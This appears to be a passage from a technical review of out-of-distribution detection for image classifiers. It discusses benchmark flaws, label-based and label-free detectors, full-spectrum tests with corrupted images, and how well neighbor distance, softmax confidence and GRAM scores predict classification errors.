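Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, agrees that detectors miss information that a network contains, but shows that some apparent failures on near inputs are caused by mistakes in the test. One benchmark of scanned documents used memos as the "unfamiliar" class, although the network had trained on memos and the bank contained them. Neighbor distance had an AUROC of 63.4% because it correctly gave memos familiar scores. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 92.4%.

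When this mistake is present, a classifier trained with labels usually separates the supposedly unfamiliar class almost perfectly, while detectors without labels do badly. In tests with known answers, this pattern appeared in 18 of 20 faulty set-ups and 1 of 32 sound ones. Balachandran then checked 24 standard pairs of datasets and found the pattern in only one, CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, which he attributes to real difficulty. This kind of error therefore can't explain the weak near results on ImageNet.

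Even in sound tests, labels made a big difference. When the unfamiliar inputs came from a newsgroup about Mac hardware, detectors without labels had AUROCs between 51% and 60%, close to chance, while a linear classifier with labeled examples reached 88%. Although the classifier used measurements of how the embedding changes when parts of the network are switched off, rather than the embedding itself, the result suggests that the network contains much of the evidence the other detectors missed, but that a detector needs examples of unfamiliar inputs to find it.

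Another response is to compute distances with a network that wasn't trained specifically to recognize the familiar classes. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that DINOv2 detects unfamiliar images well without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning it on ImageNet-1k made detection worse on three of four test sets, as one would expect if training on fixed classes discards useful features.

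General features can still fail on unfamiliar images from the same domain as the familiar ones, though. *Beyond the Class Subspace* tested a Gaussian score on the features of a teacher network, which the paper also uses to guide the training of single-domain classifiers. The score's average FPR95 was 1.1% for unfamiliar images from other domains but 81.2% for those from the same domain. The paper calls detection within a single domain "largely unsolved".

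### Familiar classes in changed conditions

The opposite error is to flag a familiar object because the picture looks different, as can happen with a blurred photograph of a dog.

Zhang and colleagues measured this with what they call full-spectrum tests. They added three kinds of changed images to the familiar ImageNet test set and counted them all as familiar:

- images with 15 types of corruption, such as blur, at five levels of severity
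- images of familiar objects in other styles
- new photographs of the original classes, which differ slightly because people collected them separately

The unfamiliar images stayed the same. For most detectors, AUROC on the near sets fell by more than 10 points. It fell from 76.0% to 60.8% for maximum softmax probability and from 73.8% to 61.2% for SHE, which is similar to neighbor distance because it compares an embedding with a stored pattern for the predicted class. MOS, which trains a network with classes arranged in groups, had the smallest drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%.

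Flagging a changed image can help the user if the classifier would have mislabeled it. Classification accuracy was only 54% on this larger familiar set, compared with 76% on the ordinary one, so the classifier mislabeled nearly half of the images. The benchmark would penalize a detector even if it rejected only those images.

Park and colleagues tested neighbor distance on the mildest of these changes, the newly collected photographs. On ResNet-50, the FPR95 of neighbor distance rose only from 42.7% to 44.6%, while the energy score's rose from 40.0% to 44.7% and Nearest Neighbor Guidance's from 27.8% to 30.8%. But computing FPR95 means resetting the threshold so that 95% of the changed images pass. A deployed detector would keep its old threshold and could reject far more than 5% of them, so these figures don't measure how many extra false alarms the change would cause.

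Training on augmented images can reduce the problem. AugMix, which blends several altered versions of each training image, raised SHE's full-spectrum AUROC on the near sets from 61.2% to 69.7%, but the result on the far sets stayed at 83%. Training a network to be uncertain about unfamiliar images may have the opposite effect. When Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network this way, its accuracy on changed images of the familiar classes fell by more than 10%.

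### Does distance predict the classifier's mistakes?

The distance score performed only weakly in tests by Krumpl and colleagues. They measured how well a score separates correct from incorrect predictions on familiar ImageNet images, and each of these groups from unfamiliar images. The figures are AUROC in percent across the 56 networks. GRAM checks whether correlations between features in many layers are normal for the training data.

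| Comparison | Neighbor distance | MSP | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and incorrect predictions | 63.15 | 84.75 | 50.03 |
| Correct predictions and unfamiliar images | 89.13 | 90.72 | 89.67 |
| Incorrect predictions and unfamiliar images | 83.96 | 67.70 | 89.66 |

If we take one correct and one incorrect prediction at random, the incorrect one has the larger neighbor distance about 63% of the time. An image can be close to many stored examples and still be hard to classify, like the blurry cat or dog. Softmax confidence responds directly to competition between classes, so it predicts errors much better than neighbor distance does.

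That same sensitivity makes softmax confidence worse for detecting unfamiliar images. A misclassified familiar image often gets a softmax score as low as an unfamiliar one's, while its neighbor distance usually still marks it as familiar. Over all familiar images, neighbor distance had an AUROC of 87.9%. The softmax figures average to about 85%, given that roughly three-quarters of the predictions were correct.

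GRAM shows that a score can detect unfamiliar images without being able to predict errors. It did about as well as neighbor distance at the first task, or slightly better, but no better than chance at the second.
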